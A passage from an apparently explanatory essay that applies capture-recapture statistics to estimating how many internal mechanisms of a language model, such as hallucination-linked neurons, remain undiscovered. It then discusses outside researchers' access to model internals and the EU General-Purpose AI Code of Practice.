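For mechanisms, let n₁ be the number that the company's investigators found, n₂ the number that outsiders found, and m the number that both found. If the two groups search independently and every mechanism is equally easy to find, the company's share of the outsiders' findings, m/n₂, should be about the same as its share of all the mechanisms, n₁/N. Rearranging gives

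N = n₁ · n₂ / m

In an invented case, the company has found 12 mechanisms, outsiders have found 9, and 6 are on both lists. The company found 6 of the outsiders' 9, or two thirds, so its 12 should be about two thirds of the total, which makes 18. The two lists contain 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different mechanisms, which leaves 3 that neither group has seen. A correction for small samples, due to the statistician Chapman, gives almost the same total:

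(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 13 × 10/7 − 1 ≈ 17.6

Shared tools make the estimate too low. Suppose both groups rely on sparse autoencoders, and the model has another 12 mechanisms that these can't represent. The counts are still 12, 9 and 6, and the formula still gives 18, but the true total is 30. A milder version of the problem arises whenever some mechanisms are easier to find than others, because both groups tend to find the easy ones, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate.

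Other errors push the estimate up. Outsiders have little reason to publish what a company has already announced, which reduces the overlap. False findings also raise the estimate. If two of the three mechanisms found only by outsiders are not real, n₂ falls to 7 and the estimate to 14, with one mechanism unseen. It is also hard to decide whether two findings match, as the comparison between H-Neurons and known-name features shows. If reviewers decide that one of the six shared findings is really two different mechanisms, m falls to 5 and the estimate rises to 21.6.

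Software engineers use this method to estimate how many faults remain after people have inspected a program. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, say it was introduced to software inspection in 1992. The same problems arise in that field. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A company that compares its own list with a single outside list has the equivalent of only two inspectors.

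A rough estimate may be good enough for deciding whether to search again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 faults each, varying the inspectors' skill and how hard the faults were to find. Chapman's version of capture-recapture led to the best decisions about reinspection, and beat the usual practice of never reinspecting. They explain how an inaccurate estimate can lead to the right decision. If inspectors find 20 of 30 faults and the method estimates a total of 24, they have found more than 57% by either total. Since 57% is the average for software inspections, a company that only wanted to beat the average would be right to stop there.

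In the invented case, the company has found at most 12 of about 18 mechanisms, or 67%. If it wanted to find 80%, it should keep searching. Shared tools would strengthen the case for continuing, because any mechanisms the tools miss are left out of the count. For the same reason, an estimate above 80% would be a weak argument for stopping.

### What outside checking depends on

Outsiders can judge whether a developer missed a mechanism only if they can examine the model's internals. Open weights allow the most independent checking, because researchers don't need the company's permission or help. Researchers can also keep studying the same version for years, whereas a company may withdraw a version it offers only online.

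Ready-made tools save outsiders much of the expense. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, the same month as the H-Neurons paper, and named hallucination among the problems it hoped researchers would study. The collection covers both Gemma models in which the Tsinghua team found H-Neurons, so anyone could use it to compare H-Neurons with known-name features. Besides sparse autoencoders, it includes transcoders, which work much like the second network Anthropic used to study Haiku. Cavus and colleagues suggest the related experiment of breaking the group of neurons around each H-Neuron into features.

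For closed models, outsiders need an agreement with the company, such as the one between Anthropic and METR. Charnock and colleagues discuss what companies risk by granting deeper access. Even the probabilities a model assigns to tokens can reveal details of its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. A company can reduce these risks by letting evaluators run their tools through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Other safeguards include temporary accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements. Setting them up takes staff time, which some companies may be short of.

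The European Commission describes its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool to help companies meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and relevant training data. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

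The words "as appropriate" give companies wide discretion. Charnock and colleagues note that the code allows best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes, but does not define the access each involves. In their reading, text-only access with minimal information counts as current best practice, and full access to the internals counts as "more innovative". They suggest full access mainly for models with a large increase in abilities, or where the decision to release depends on the results.

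Hallucination also has a minor place in the code. Companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A tendency to hallucinate appears only in a list of possible sources of risk, so a company could follow the code carefully and never look for anything like H-Neurons.

The code is more useful to someone who already has a finding to report. Its examples of monitoring after release include anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding bugs, and support for independent research. Companies agree not to retaliate against evaluators they have given access, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. They also agree not to delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would make a serious risk worse.

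A report about a mechanism needs more detail than one about a bad answer. It should give the exact model version, the prompts, the code, the neurons or features involved and the results of the controls, so that others can check it. If the developer dates each report on arrival and replies with what it finds in its own records, it will be harder for either side to change its account of what happened later.

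For closed models, though, outsiders may be unable to find a mechanism to report. The code asks companies to give independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning. It doesn't mention activations at this stage. An evaluator with only that access could show that Gemini or Claude invents facts, but couldn't look for the neurons involved.
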